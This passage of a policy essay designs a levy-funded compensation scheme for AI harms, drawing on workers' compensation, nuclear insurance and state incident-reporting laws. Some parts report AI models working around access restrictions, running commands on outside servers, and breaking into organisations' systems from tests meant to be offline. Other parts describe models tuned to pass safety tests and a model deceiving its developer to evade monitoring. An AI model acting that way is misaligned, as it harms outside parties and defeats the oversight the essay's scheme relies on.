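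A second difficulty is that insurers estimate insured losses, and many are now excluding AI from their policies. An insurer that has excluded it could truthfully answer that an AI disaster would cost it nothing. The fund should ask for the total damage, including uninsured losses, since people without cover are the most likely to need compensation. With that change, the scenarios would complement a survey like Trout's. Insurers would estimate the damage and experts the probability, and the fund could then divide the industry's expected loss among developers using the evidence on each one.

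### Bands or exact rates

Raters can already measure some everyday harms fairly exactly. For example, they can give a model 200,000 medical questions and count the dangerous answers. If they find 20, the true rate is probably between 12 and 31 per 200,000, and a larger sample would narrow that range. The fund could use such results to charge one developer 40% more than another for each page of text. The questions have to resemble what patients ask, but researchers can work on that.

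There is less evidence on damage by AI agents, but it should improve. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. It treats catastrophes, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, as a separate problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers currently lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. It cites cyber insurance as a warning, because that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify its customers' security.

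Developers' risk of causing a catastrophe should be rated in broad bands, because a precise rate such as $4.37 per unit of compute would look more scientific but contain no more information. Suppose raters can only estimate a developer's hazard rate to within a factor of three in either direction. The true rate for a developer rated at $1 could then be anywhere from 33 cents to $3, and for one rated at $9 it could be anywhere from $3 to $27. The ranges for any two ratings less than nine times apart overlap, so even if the most dangerous developer is 80 times as dangerous as the safest, raters can distinguish only about three levels of risk.

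The bands also have to differ enough in price to matter. Existing systems vary widely:

| System | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC, large banks, before adjustments | 5 basis points | 32 basis points | 6.4 |
| Single Resolution Fund, multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Original vaccine tax, per dose | $0.06 | $4.56 | 76 |
| The same vaccines since 1997, per dose | $0.75 | $2.25 | 3 |

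The European range is too narrow for AI, since a reckless developer would pay less than twice as much as a careful one. Charging 80 times as much would be too wide, because raters will put some developers in the wrong band. The average risk within each band is then closer to the industry average than the ratings suggest. Charges in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 would be a reasonable start for the catastrophe account:

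- A developer pays the lowest rate if outside testers, with full access, confirm that its models cannot give serious help with a catastrophe or cause one themselves.
- It pays the middle rate if its models could do so, but outsiders have attacked its safeguards and its security and found both hard to defeat.
- It pays the highest rate if its models could do so and it lacks that evidence, or if it refuses to let outsiders test them.

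If three developers with equal compute are in different bands and together have to raise $120 million, they pay $9.2 million, $27.7 million and $83.1 million. If the developer in the highest band qualified for the middle rate, its bill would fall to $51.4 million, so it could spend anything less than $31.7 million a year on security and outside tests and still save money. On the evidence so far, a highly capable model with published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would probably belong in the highest band, because its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it. Anthropic would not qualify for the lowest band on misalignment, because METR could not confidently rule out the danger.

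With bands, unlike the FDIC's sliding scale, a small change in test results can triple the bill of a developer near a boundary or cut it by two thirds. Such a developer will argue hard about its results and may tune its models to pass the tests. The fund can make these jumps smaller by adding intermediate bands later, once repeated tests show that different evaluators agree closely enough to distinguish developers in the narrower bands.

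## Adjusting the levy for past incidents

Advance ratings sort developers into a few broad bands, and two developers in the same band may still differ a great deal. Their records could help the fund to tell them apart. Under experience rating, the fund would multiply each developer's levy by an incident modifier, m. It is above 1 for a developer with a worse record than its rating predicted and below 1 for one with a better record. The estimate of expected loss then becomes

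r = a × h × m

American insurers already adjust premiums for past workplace injuries. Their formula works well for common accidents, but it also shows why rare ones are a problem.

### How an employer's record changes its premium

Workers' compensation insurance pays employees who get hurt at work, whether or not the employer was at fault. The insurer sets a rate for each type of job, then multiplies the resulting premium by a modifier based on the employer's past claims. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates these modifiers in most American states. In an example from its *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a roofing company's rates are 75 cents per $100 of wages for office staff and $63.17 for roofers, which comes to $126,865 a year before the modifier. With a modifier of 1.25, the company pays $158,581.

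NCCI compares the employer's losses over about three years with the losses it would expect from an average employer with the same jobs and payroll. It splits each loss into a primary loss, which in most states is the first $18,000, and an excess loss, which is anything above that. For example, a $100,000 injury has a primary loss of $18,000 and an excess loss of $82,000. The modifier depends far more on primary losses, because the number of accidents predicts an employer's future costs better than the cost of any one accident. NCCI also caps each loss at a limit that varies by state, for example $250,000.

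The formula is

M = [Aₚ + W × Aₑ + (1 − W) × Eₑ + B] / (E + B)

- Aₚ and Aₑ are the employer's actual primary and excess losses.
- Eₑ is its expected excess loss, and E is its total expected loss, primary and excess together.
- W is the weight on the employer's own excess losses. It is small for small employers and grows with size.
- B is the "ballast", an amount that NCCI adds above and below the line to keep M close to 1.

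One employer in NCCI's guide has these losses:

| | Primary | Excess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | $56,172 | $120,018 | $176,190 |
| Actual | $68,584 | $31,985 | $100,569 |

With W = 0.14 and B = $47,400, the modifier is

M = (68,584 + 0.14 × 31,985 + 0.86 × 120,018 + 47,400) / (176,190 + 47,400) = 1.00

This employer's injuries cost 43% less than expected, yet it gets no discount. Its primary losses were $12,412 above the expected amount, and its excess losses were $88,033 below. Only 14% of the excess difference counts, or $12,325, so the two amounts almost cancel out.

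Other records for the same employer would give these modifiers:

| Losses in the period | Modifier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| One of $50,000 | 0.77 |
| Ten of $5,000 | 0.90 |
| One of $500,000, capped at $250,000 | 0.90 |

Ten small accidents raise the premium as much as one accident that costs ten times their combined total. This is reasonable as a forecast, but a fund that copied the premium formula would hardly raise the levy of a developer whose only incident was a disaster.

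Two other NCCI rules could stop a developer from clearing its record by moving its models to a new subsidiary. When a company changes hands, the new owner usually inherits its record, and NCCI combines the records of companies under the same majority ownership. However, an AI fund would need to use more recent records than NCCI does. A modifier for 2021 typically uses policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, because insurers need time to value the claims. By then a frontier developer would have replaced every model in its record, perhaps several times.

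### How much weight a record deserves

Actuaries call the weight on a payer's own record its credibility, Z. The standard formula is

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the amount of experience, which may be years, expected losses or the number of events that an average payer would have had. The constant k is the amount of experience at which the payer's own record and the group average deserve equal weight. It is large if results depend mostly on luck, and small if payers really do differ from each other. The modifier is then

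m = Z × (actual losses / expected losses) + (1 − Z)

A payer with twice the expected losses gets a modifier of 1.1 if Z is 0.1, and 1.9 if Z is 0.9.

NCCI's formula has the same structure. For primary losses, credibility is E / (E + B), where expected losses (E) replace n and the ballast (B) replaces k, although the ballast is larger for larger employers. The example employer's credibility is 0.79 for primary losses and W times that, or 0.11, for excess losses. Pennsylvania runs its own system, and PCRB's *Section VI Rating Procedure* also sets credibility according to expected losses. SAIF's *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy* outlines a later NCCI proposal that would give large employers' records more credibility and small employers' records less.

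### Whether experience rating prevents injuries

The economist John Ruser tested experience rating by studying what happened when American states raised benefits. Higher benefits give workers more reason to claim. They also give employers, mainly large ones, more reason to prevent injuries, because a small employer's premium hardly depends on its own record. Ruser found that higher benefits led to more reported injuries in manufacturing, but the increase was smaller where employers were larger. Experience rating would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between large and small factories, such as whether they have full-time safety staff.

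Deaths are better evidence, since an employer can't easily hide one. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on workplace deaths. They estimated that fatality rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation, and attributed this to the incentive that higher premiums give employers to improve safety. But the estimate covers workers' compensation as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the modifier, and it relies on workers' circumstances in a single year.

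In a 2007 systematic review, Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. Much of this research counts claims, but a company can have fewer claims without having fewer injuries. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed companies in Quebec and found that experience rating led them to do more for safety, but also to put more effort into managing and contesting claims.

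NCCI designs its rules with this behaviour in mind. In most states, a claim that involves only medical bills counts at 30% of its cost, partly because employers otherwise have a reason to pay the doctor themselves and not report the claim. Employers can also manipulate the expected losses. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* that when insurance became more expensive, employees earned a larger wage premium for the risk of a fatal accident while doing work outside their official duties. They take this as evidence that many companies register employees under safer jobs than they really do. A developer could similarly report an agent's actions as ordinary chatbot answers if the levy on those were lower.

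An AI fund could similarly lead developers both to improve safety and to conceal more incidents. Concealment would probably be a bigger problem for incidents that only the developer can see, such as a model's behaviour during internal tests.

### Why clean years are weak evidence about disasters

Developer A has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and developer B has a 2% chance. The probability that each gets through ten years without one is

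A: 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

B: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817

Ten clean years are therefore only 1.11 times as likely for a developer like A as for one like B (0.904 / 0.817). A rater who started out thinking a developer equally likely to be either type would now put the probability that it is the safer type at 52.5%. The rater's estimate of its yearly risk would fall from 1.5% to 1.475%, which justifies a discount of less than 2%. The rater would need about 227 clean years to favour the safer type by ten to one.

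A disaster is twice as likely in any given year for B as for A, so a single disaster would raise the estimate from 1.5% to about 1.67%. That alone would justify a surcharge of only 11%, though an investigation of the causes could reveal much more.

The credibility formula leads to the same conclusion. Let n be the number of events an average developer would have had. If events are independent and the developers' true rates vary with a standard deviation as large as their average, k is one event. At an average risk of 1% a year, ten years amount to a tenth of an event, and

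Z = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9%

so even a perfect decade would cut the levy by only 9%. Pooling the records of five developers would help to estimate the average risk for the industry, but it would not help the fund decide which of the five is more dangerous.

### What frequent warning events add

Events that happen many times a year are much more informative. They might include a model that gets out of a test environment, or a monitoring system that stays switched off for a week. If a safer developer has ten such events a year on average and a more dangerous one has twenty, the evidence from a year with exactly ten is

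(10/20)¹⁰ × e²⁰⁻¹⁰ = e¹⁰ / 2¹⁰ ≈ 21

A single year therefore favours the safer type by about 21 to 1. With the same assumptions as before, credibility is 10/11, or 91%.

That figure treats the ten events as independent. If each software fault causes five similar events, the rater has seen only two faults, and the expected rate is either two or four faults a year. The evidence then falls to 1.8 to 1. The fund should count repeated events from the same fault as one, unless the developer knew about the fault and left it in place.

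Warning events are useful only if developers with higher rates of them are also more likely to cause a disaster. A model that often gives impolite answers may be no more likely than others to attack a power grid. Even relevant events differ in how likely they are to turn into a disaster. If one developer has 20 warning events a year, each with a 0.01% chance of turning into a disaster, its yearly risk is about 0.2%. Another developer with 5 events a year, each with a 0.1% chance, has a yearly risk of about 0.5%, which is two and a half times as high.

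### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates such chances for reactors. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that brings a plant closer to damage to the reactor core, the worst kind of accident, without causing it. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, its staff work in three steps:

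1. They screen every event report that plant operators must file, and drop those that clearly do not matter.
2. They calculate a probability for the rest. For an event such as a loss of outside power, it is the probability that core damage would follow. For broken equipment, it is the increase in the probability of core damage while the equipment was out of order.
3. They classify an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, with a somewhat higher threshold for some events. From one in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and from one in 1,000 a "significant" one.

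Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 event reports for 2024. The commission's staff dropped 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. Through an inspection, they found a tenth precursor that the operator had not reported.

In the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, these two carried about 67 times as much risk as the other 72. A levy that charged the same for every precursor would greatly undercharge for these two and overcharge for most of the rest.

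The programme also assesses risk separately from blame. In 2023 an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant. The NRC decided that the operator had not performed deficiently, but Hunter still lists a precursor for each of the plant's two reactors, with probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000. A levy that works like strict liability should likewise count incidents whether or not the developer was at fault.

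The programme is a less certain guide for rating individual companies. Its main purpose has been to measure the combined risk from all American plants, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The South Texas plant had three precursors in 2024, after only one in all the programme's earlier years. The plant may have become more dangerous, or it may have been unlucky that year.

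AI raters would also have far less information for judging an incident's severity. The NRC has a model of each plant that lists which equipment would have to fail next for the core to melt. Nobody has such a model of how an escaped AI agent could cause a disaster, so an AI fund would have to sort incidents into a few broad classes of severity. Spacing the classes by factors of ten, as the NRC does for its inspection findings, would at least keep a hundred trivial events from outweighing a near-disaster.

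### Incident reports in California and New York

Two state laws will soon produce official reports of AI incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

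Both states define a critical safety incident as any of four things, which the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists for New York:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law defines such a risk by its potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.
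- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, and only the fourth resembles a precursor. Under these definitions, if someone stole the weights of even a very dangerous model, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

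The definition New York's legislature first passed was much closer to what a fund needs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of safety controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An incident did not have to cause harm, but it did have to give demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A fund could use that wording in its own rules.

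Access to the reports is another obstacle. Both states keep them out of public records and publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The fund can't use these summaries to adjust an individual developer's levy. Both laws let officials pass reports to some other government bodies, so a fund run by a public agency might obtain them. The law creating the fund should expressly allow it to do so.

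The fines for hiding an incident are also small. In California, a large developer that fails to report one risks a fine of up to $1 million. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, which publishes information on insurance and risk. If reporting an incident added 20% to a $100 million levy, a developer that hid it would save $20 million, provided the fund never collected the surcharge. The developer would then come out ahead even if it were certain to pay the fine.

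### Scoring two disclosures from 2026

A simple scale for AI incidents could have three classes:

| Points | State of the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1 | A restriction failed, but other safeguards still stood between the model and serious harm |
| 10 | The model or an intruder broke into outside systems, and the damage stayed limited |
| 100 | Little except luck prevented a disaster |

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour into four categories, including working around access restrictions, submitting a sensitive form and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and says it notified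 each agency involved. By Anthropic's account, running commands on the server would score 10 points, because the model got into an outside system, and the other three categories would score 1 point each, for a total of 13.

An earlier disclosure would score higher if its incidents had separate causes. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The tests should have had no internet access. Each incident would score 10 points because the models got into outside systems, making a total of 30. If an investigation traced all three to the same gap in the test set-up, the total would fall to 10, below the October score.

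A plain count would also score October higher, with four categories against three incidents, although Anthropic considers the October behaviour significantly less severe. A finer scale could give more points to a break-in that reaches further into a company's systems. But a developer has a financial interest in how severely its incidents are rated, so the fund's own raters should assign the points after seeing the full records.

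The state laws would probably not have required a report in either case. Neither account mentions a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the only remaining category is deceiving the developer, which is hard to meet because it requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

### Candour and the cost of reporting

Anthropic found the July incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. A developer with the same incident rate that checked only 1,000 runs would find 0.02 incidents on average, so it would almost certainly report none. If the levy depended on reported incidents, Anthropic would pay more than that developer because it reviewed more runs.

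The number of incidents a developer finds is roughly the true number multiplied by the share it detects. A developer that has 10 incidents and detects 90% of them reports 9, while one that has 40 and detects 10% reports 4. The second is four times as dangerous as the first but looks less than half as dangerous. A surcharge based on reported incidents also gives the first developer a reason to search less.

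The simplest remedy is to waive the surcharge if a developer reports an incident promptly. The fund could also charge part of it, as NCCI does for medical claims, or rely on penalties for concealment. How large those penalties must be depends on the chance of discovery. For a surcharge of $20 million, and a developer that pays the surcharge plus a penalty if the fund discovers a hidden incident, honesty is cheaper under these conditions:

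| Surcharge after a prompt report | Penalty needed if discovery is 10% likely | Penalty needed if discovery is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Full, $20 million | over $180 million | over $20 million |
| 30%, $6 million | over $40 million | none |
| None | none | none |

At a 10% chance of discovery, even the reduced surcharge would require penalties far above the present fines in California and New York. Better detection helps more than a discount alone. Whistleblowers can detect some incidents, and SB 53 already protects employees who work on critical safety incidents. Both states also accept reports from the public. Under a fixed-total levy, competitors would also have a reason to report each other's incidents, but they might exaggerate them for the same reason.

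If the fund waived the surcharge for every reported incident, a developer could keep reporting incidents and never pay it. The waiver should therefore cover only the first incident from each cause. If the same failure happens again after the developer has had time to repair it, the developer should pay the full surcharge.

Weighting by severity keeps the charge for minor incidents low, so developers would report more of them. But it increases the reward for hiding a serious incident or making it sound trivial. Before anyone wrote the report, a developer's lawyers would know that a near-disaster, at 100 points, costs as much as a hundred small failures.

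None of these rules removes the advantage a developer gains by not looking for incidents. The fund could remove it by having outside auditors search a random sample of every developer's records with the same method, for example 100,000 agent runs per developer each year. The incident modifier would depend on what the auditors find, while a developer's own reports would lead to repairs and better tests without raising its levy, so searching less would not lower its levy. Developers might still tamper with the records, and the fund should reserve the large penalties for that. A random sample would rarely catch the worst incidents, however, so the fund would still need prompt reports of those.

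The three accounts need different modifiers. For everyday harms, victims file the claims, and a large chatbot developer could have thousands a year, so the fund should give the developer's own record nearly full weight. The fund should decide those claims itself and give developers little opportunity to contest them individually. For damage by agents, the modifier could be based on the audited sample, perhaps staying between 0.7 and 1.5 until the auditors know how well minor incidents predict expensive ones.

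For catastrophes, the multiplier m should stay at 1. A severe precursor should prompt a new test of the developer's safeguards. If they fail, the developer moves to a higher band. Multiplying the levy as well would charge the developer twice for the same weakness.

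## Collecting after a disaster, and covering those who cannot or will not pay

Risk ratings set each developer's share of a bill, but not when it is due. Timing hardly matters for everyday harms, because claims arrive steadily and a yearly levy can cover them. But a catastrophe could cost $30 billion in a single year after a long period with no such claims. The fund has to collect that money either well in advance or afterwards, from whichever developers can still pay.

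### Paying before or after the loss

The main drawback of collecting in advance is the cost of holding the money. Suppose developers pay $10 billion into a reserve against a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the money could earn 12% in their own businesses but can safely earn 4% in the fund, the reserve costs them $800 million a year in lost returns, although the expected payout is only $100 million a year.

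Under retrospective assessment, the fund bills developers only after a loss. Until then, the $10 billion stays in their businesses. But a major AI disaster would probably frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry, including developers whose models had nothing to do with it, which would make the bills harder to pay. If the fund could collect only 60% of what it billed, victims would be $4 billion short. A developer that closed down before the disaster would pay nothing, even if it had created part of the risk.

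Requiring collateral can make developers' promises to pay more credible. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by American nuclear operators, can bill each member for ten times its annual premium after a large loss. According to the credit rating agency AM Best, NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral. NEIL has never billed its members this way, so the arrangement is untested.

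An AI fund could require a bank guarantee from any developer without a strong credit rating. If banks charged 1% a year, guaranteeing $10 billion would cost $100 million a year, an eighth of what the reserve costs. Banks would charge financially weak developers more and might refuse to guarantee some of them. A developer that no bank will guarantee should pay in advance.

### The American nuclear scheme

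The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now relies mainly on promises of this kind. When Congress passed it, private insurers offered reactor operators at most $60 million of cover, and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with one from the industry. After an accident at any large reactor, operators would owe up to $5 million for each one they ran. By late 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so the industry's promises of $400 million and $160 million of private insurance matched the original $560 million. This effectively ended the government's indemnity for large reactors, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues.

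The amounts are now much larger. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes four layers:

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Operators buy it for each site from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, for an average of about $1.5 million a year.
2. The operators of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That makes roughly $15 billion.
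3. If this is not enough, a 5% surcharge adds up to $7.9 million per reactor and brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that sum the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $4.5 billion comes to $47.4 million per reactor. Operators can be charged at most $24,714,000 per reactor in one calendar year, according to the eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, so the payments would take two years. If an accident used up the second layer, they would take seven. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the yearly limit protects the operators' finances but could delay payments to victims.

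The limit is meant to keep payments affordable. Using 2019 financial data, Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that a sample of operators could afford $20 million to $50 million a year. Smaller operators and those with several reactors might be unable to pay more. If some defaulted, ANI would advance up to $30 million for one accident and reclaim it with interest. At present rates, that would cover little more than one reactor's payment for one year.

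No accident has reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. The insurers paid quickly, and their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. But the accident doesn't show whether 95 reactor owners would keep paying for someone else's accident for seven years.

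The scheme might also be too small. In operators' own risk studies, the off-site costs of the most extreme accidents ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The scheme's present $16.3 billion would cover 29% of the highest figure. Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because the operator responsible would not have to pay costs above the limit even if it could. An AI fund can cap the other developers' contributions without capping the responsible developer's liability.

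The second-layer assessment is the same for every reactor, however safe it is, but the premium for first-layer private insurance varies with risk. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect plants partly to gather information for setting premiums, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. The premium depends on the reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history, although size and location usually matter most. ANI therefore already has the evidence to rate plants, but the scheme uses it for only the first $500 million, about 3% of the total.

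### Seventeen years without a formula

Congress has once called for a retrospective levy that varies with risk. The United States belongs to an international convention under which governments jointly pay for nuclear damage that a country's own scheme does not cover. A 2007 law makes American suppliers of nuclear equipment and services pay the US contribution after certain accidents abroad. The Department of Energy must write the formula for dividing that contribution among the suppliers.

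In the Federal Register (2014), the department proposed rating each supplier either by the particular goods and services it exported or by the part of the nuclear sector that used them. Both alternatives left out small suppliers and limited what any one company could owe. The department's examples put the US contribution at about $70 million at first, and about $150 million if all 30 countries with nuclear power joined.

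The convention took effect in April 2015. In February 2025, more than 17 years after the law, the Congressional Research Service reported that the formula was still under development and that the industry worried about how the department would divide the cost. If an accident had happened in the meantime, the government would have owed money with no rule for collecting it from the suppliers. A law creating an AI fund should therefore include a simple formula that applies until the agency adopts a better one.

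### Friedman's shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a retrospective assessment. If a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers pay the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would approximate riskiness from inputs such as compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products. Friedman models this on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims left by a failed competitor.

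This would help the patients in the hospital attack that caused $30 billion of damage, where the developer had only $2 billion. The other developers would owe the remaining $28 billion. If there were three, with riskiness in the ratio 5:3:2, they would pay $14 billion, $8.4 billion and $5.6 billion. The scheme would not help the patients in the other hospital case, because someone must first win a judgment against a particular developer, and nobody can tell which of four models wrote the code. Friedman accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held developers liable.

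The suggested formula mostly measures a developer's size. A developer that doubled its spending on security would owe as much as before, since its compute, parameter count and revenue would not change. Friedman compares the formula to the FDIC's, but the FDIC also scores a bank's condition. Developers would have more reason to be careful if the formula multiplied compute by the 1:3:9 safety-band weights.

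Friedman considers four points at which the other developers might start to pay. Suppose the responsible developer has $20 billion and the damage is $30 billion:

| Trigger | Responsible developer pays | Other developers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion: it has nothing left | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Fixed sum, here $1 billion | $1 billion | $29 billion |
| Percentage of what it can pay, here 50% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
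| Discretion of a public authority | whatever the authority decides | the rest |

Exhaustion is the best protection against moral hazard, and Friedman calls it "likely the cleanest" option, but it requires the developer to fail first. Friedman worries that a failing developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or that less scrupulous companies might acquire its staff and assets. Any developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough, and a public authority with discretion would hear that claim after every disaster. The risk of acquisition is more serious, since a bankruptcy court would normally try to sell valuable model weights for as much as possible. A government could handle this the way it handles failed banks. Shareholders would lose their money, while an administrator would keep the security staff at work and decide who could buy the weights.

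Friedman answers the objection that sharing the cost encourages carelessness by arguing that the carelessness already exists. A judgment-proof developer already leaves part of the cost to its victims, and the scheme would move that part to its rivals. This reply is convincing with an exhaustion trigger, because the responsible developer loses everything either way. But with a fixed trigger of $1 billion, the developer in the table would shift $19 billion that it could have paid itself. Friedman would limit this by making the developer repay its rivals over time, and perhaps by excluding it from government grants and legal safe harbours.

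Exhaustion doesn't make a judgment-proof developer any more careful, however, so the pressure to be safe must come from its rivals.

### Whether rivals would monitor each other

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* presents this pressure as one of the main benefits, because developers that share the cost of each other's disasters would have a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards.

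The reason may be too weak for any one of them to act alone. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that leaves $28 billion for five rivals to pay in equal shares. The expected cost to the rivals is $28 million a year. One rival could spend $1 million on monitoring that would reduce the risk by a tenth. This would save the five rivals $2.8 million in total, but the one that paid would save only $560,000, so it would lose money unless the others shared the cost.

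Rivals also have limited information. They can buy access to a public model and test whether it helps with an attack, but they learn little from this about how the developer protects its weights or monitors the agents it uses internally. A developer would be very unlikely to give a competitor the access to unpublished evidence that Anthropic gave METR.

A shared inspector could solve both problems. Nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants alongside the NRC and ANI. For AI, the inspector might work for the fund or for a specialised mutual insurer, which is one of the options in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). It could share each developer's rating with the others without revealing how the models work. Because developers cannot order a rival to fix a danger they discover, the inspector would also need some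 power over those that ignore its advice, such as the power to move them to a higher band.

Cooperation between competitors may violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. Sharing a method for detecting stolen model weights poses little risk to customers. An agreement to delay new models for six months might prevent a disaster, but it could also protect the leading developers from a newcomer. The exemption could therefore cover the exchange of safety information automatically and require a public authority's approval for any agreement that delays a release or limits sales.

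The last difficulty is that the rivals may be unable to pay. In the example with shares of $14 billion, $8.4 billion and $5.6 billion, suppose the smallest contributor has only $3 billion. If the other two cover the missing $2.6 billion in proportion to their riskiness, their bills rise to $15.6 billion and $9.4 billion. That might bankrupt the second one too, leaving the largest contributor to pay up to $25 billion alone, depending on what the second still had. The danger is greater if the disaster has already cut the value of every AI company. A rival that expects to go bankrupt after any large disaster also has no financial reason to monitor the others, just as the first developer had none to be careful.

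A yearly limit like the nuclear one would make such a chain of failures less likely. The fund could limit each developer's yearly bill to, say, 5% of its revenue in the year before the disaster and collect the rest over later years. The government could lend the fund the money in the meantime so victims don't have to wait.

### What the responsible developer should pay

When the fund knows whose model caused a loss, it should make that developer pay the first part of the loss itself, as the shipowner does after an oil spill. This retained first loss should be large enough to matter to the developer but not so large that nobody can insure it. In the nuclear scheme it is in effect $500 million, covered by compulsory insurance. The fund should still pay the victims directly and then collect from the developer, so that a dispute between the fund and the developer does not delay compensation.

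Above the retained loss, the fund can use recourse, the right to reclaim from the responsible developer what the fund has paid. This would combine Friedman's fixed trigger with most of the deterrent effect of exhaustion. If the developer with $20 billion paid only $1 billion at first, it would owe the fund the other $19 billion as a loan. Repaying that at $1.5 billion a year, without interest, would take almost 13 years. The developer could keep employing its safety staff while it repaid the loan, but its shareholders would still bear the cost.

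Such a loan would make the fund a creditor of the developer whose risk it has to rate. The fund would lose money if a higher rating bankrupted the developer, so a separate agency should collect the debt. The law should also give the fund's claim priority over those of other lenders and stop the developer from moving its models to a new company that owes nothing.

Recourse creates a problem for the levy itself. A developer that pays a levy equal to its expected loss, and must then repay the fund in full after a disaster, pays twice for the same risk. The fund can avoid this by charging only for what it does not expect to recover. If c is the fraction of the loss that it expects to get back from the developer, including the retained first loss, the levy is

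(1 − c) × r

Suppose two developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $30 billion disaster, so r is $30 million for both. One has $2 billion in assets and the other has $20 billion, and the fund could recover all of it:

| Assets | Expected recovery per year | Levy per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | $28 million | $30 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |

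Both developers face the full expected cost of their risk, but the weaker one pays nearly three times as much in advance. This will look unfair to young companies and might keep some out of the market. Otherwise, though, their rivals or victims would bear the part of the risk that they cannot. A young company could lower its levy by buying insurance or providing a guarantee, since either would raise c.

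The calculation also makes the fund less dependent on ratings, which are least reliable for catastrophes. A wealthy developer pays mostly for the harm it actually does, and only the levy on the remainder depends on an estimate. But the fund has no recourse when nobody can identify the model responsible. For those harms c is zero, and the fund has to divide the full expected loss among developers in proportion to their shares of the risk.

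### Shares that the fund cannot collect

Even a well-designed fund will fail to collect some contributions. In Superfund cases, the part of the clean-up cost owed by bankrupt or vanished companies is called the orphan share. Courts often divide it among the solvent companies in proportion to their own shares. Since 1996, the Environmental Protection Agency has also had a policy of absorbing some of it, up to a quarter of the projected clean-up cost, when companies agree to do the work. The solvent companies therefore usually pay most of the orphan share, and the public sometimes pays part of it.

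For AI, the uncollectable share would come from three main groups, and the fund can do something different about each.

The government can make paying the levy a condition of doing business in the country. This works on a foreign developer that sells access to its model there, because it has customers and bank accounts in the country, but a foreign developer with neither can ignore the bill.

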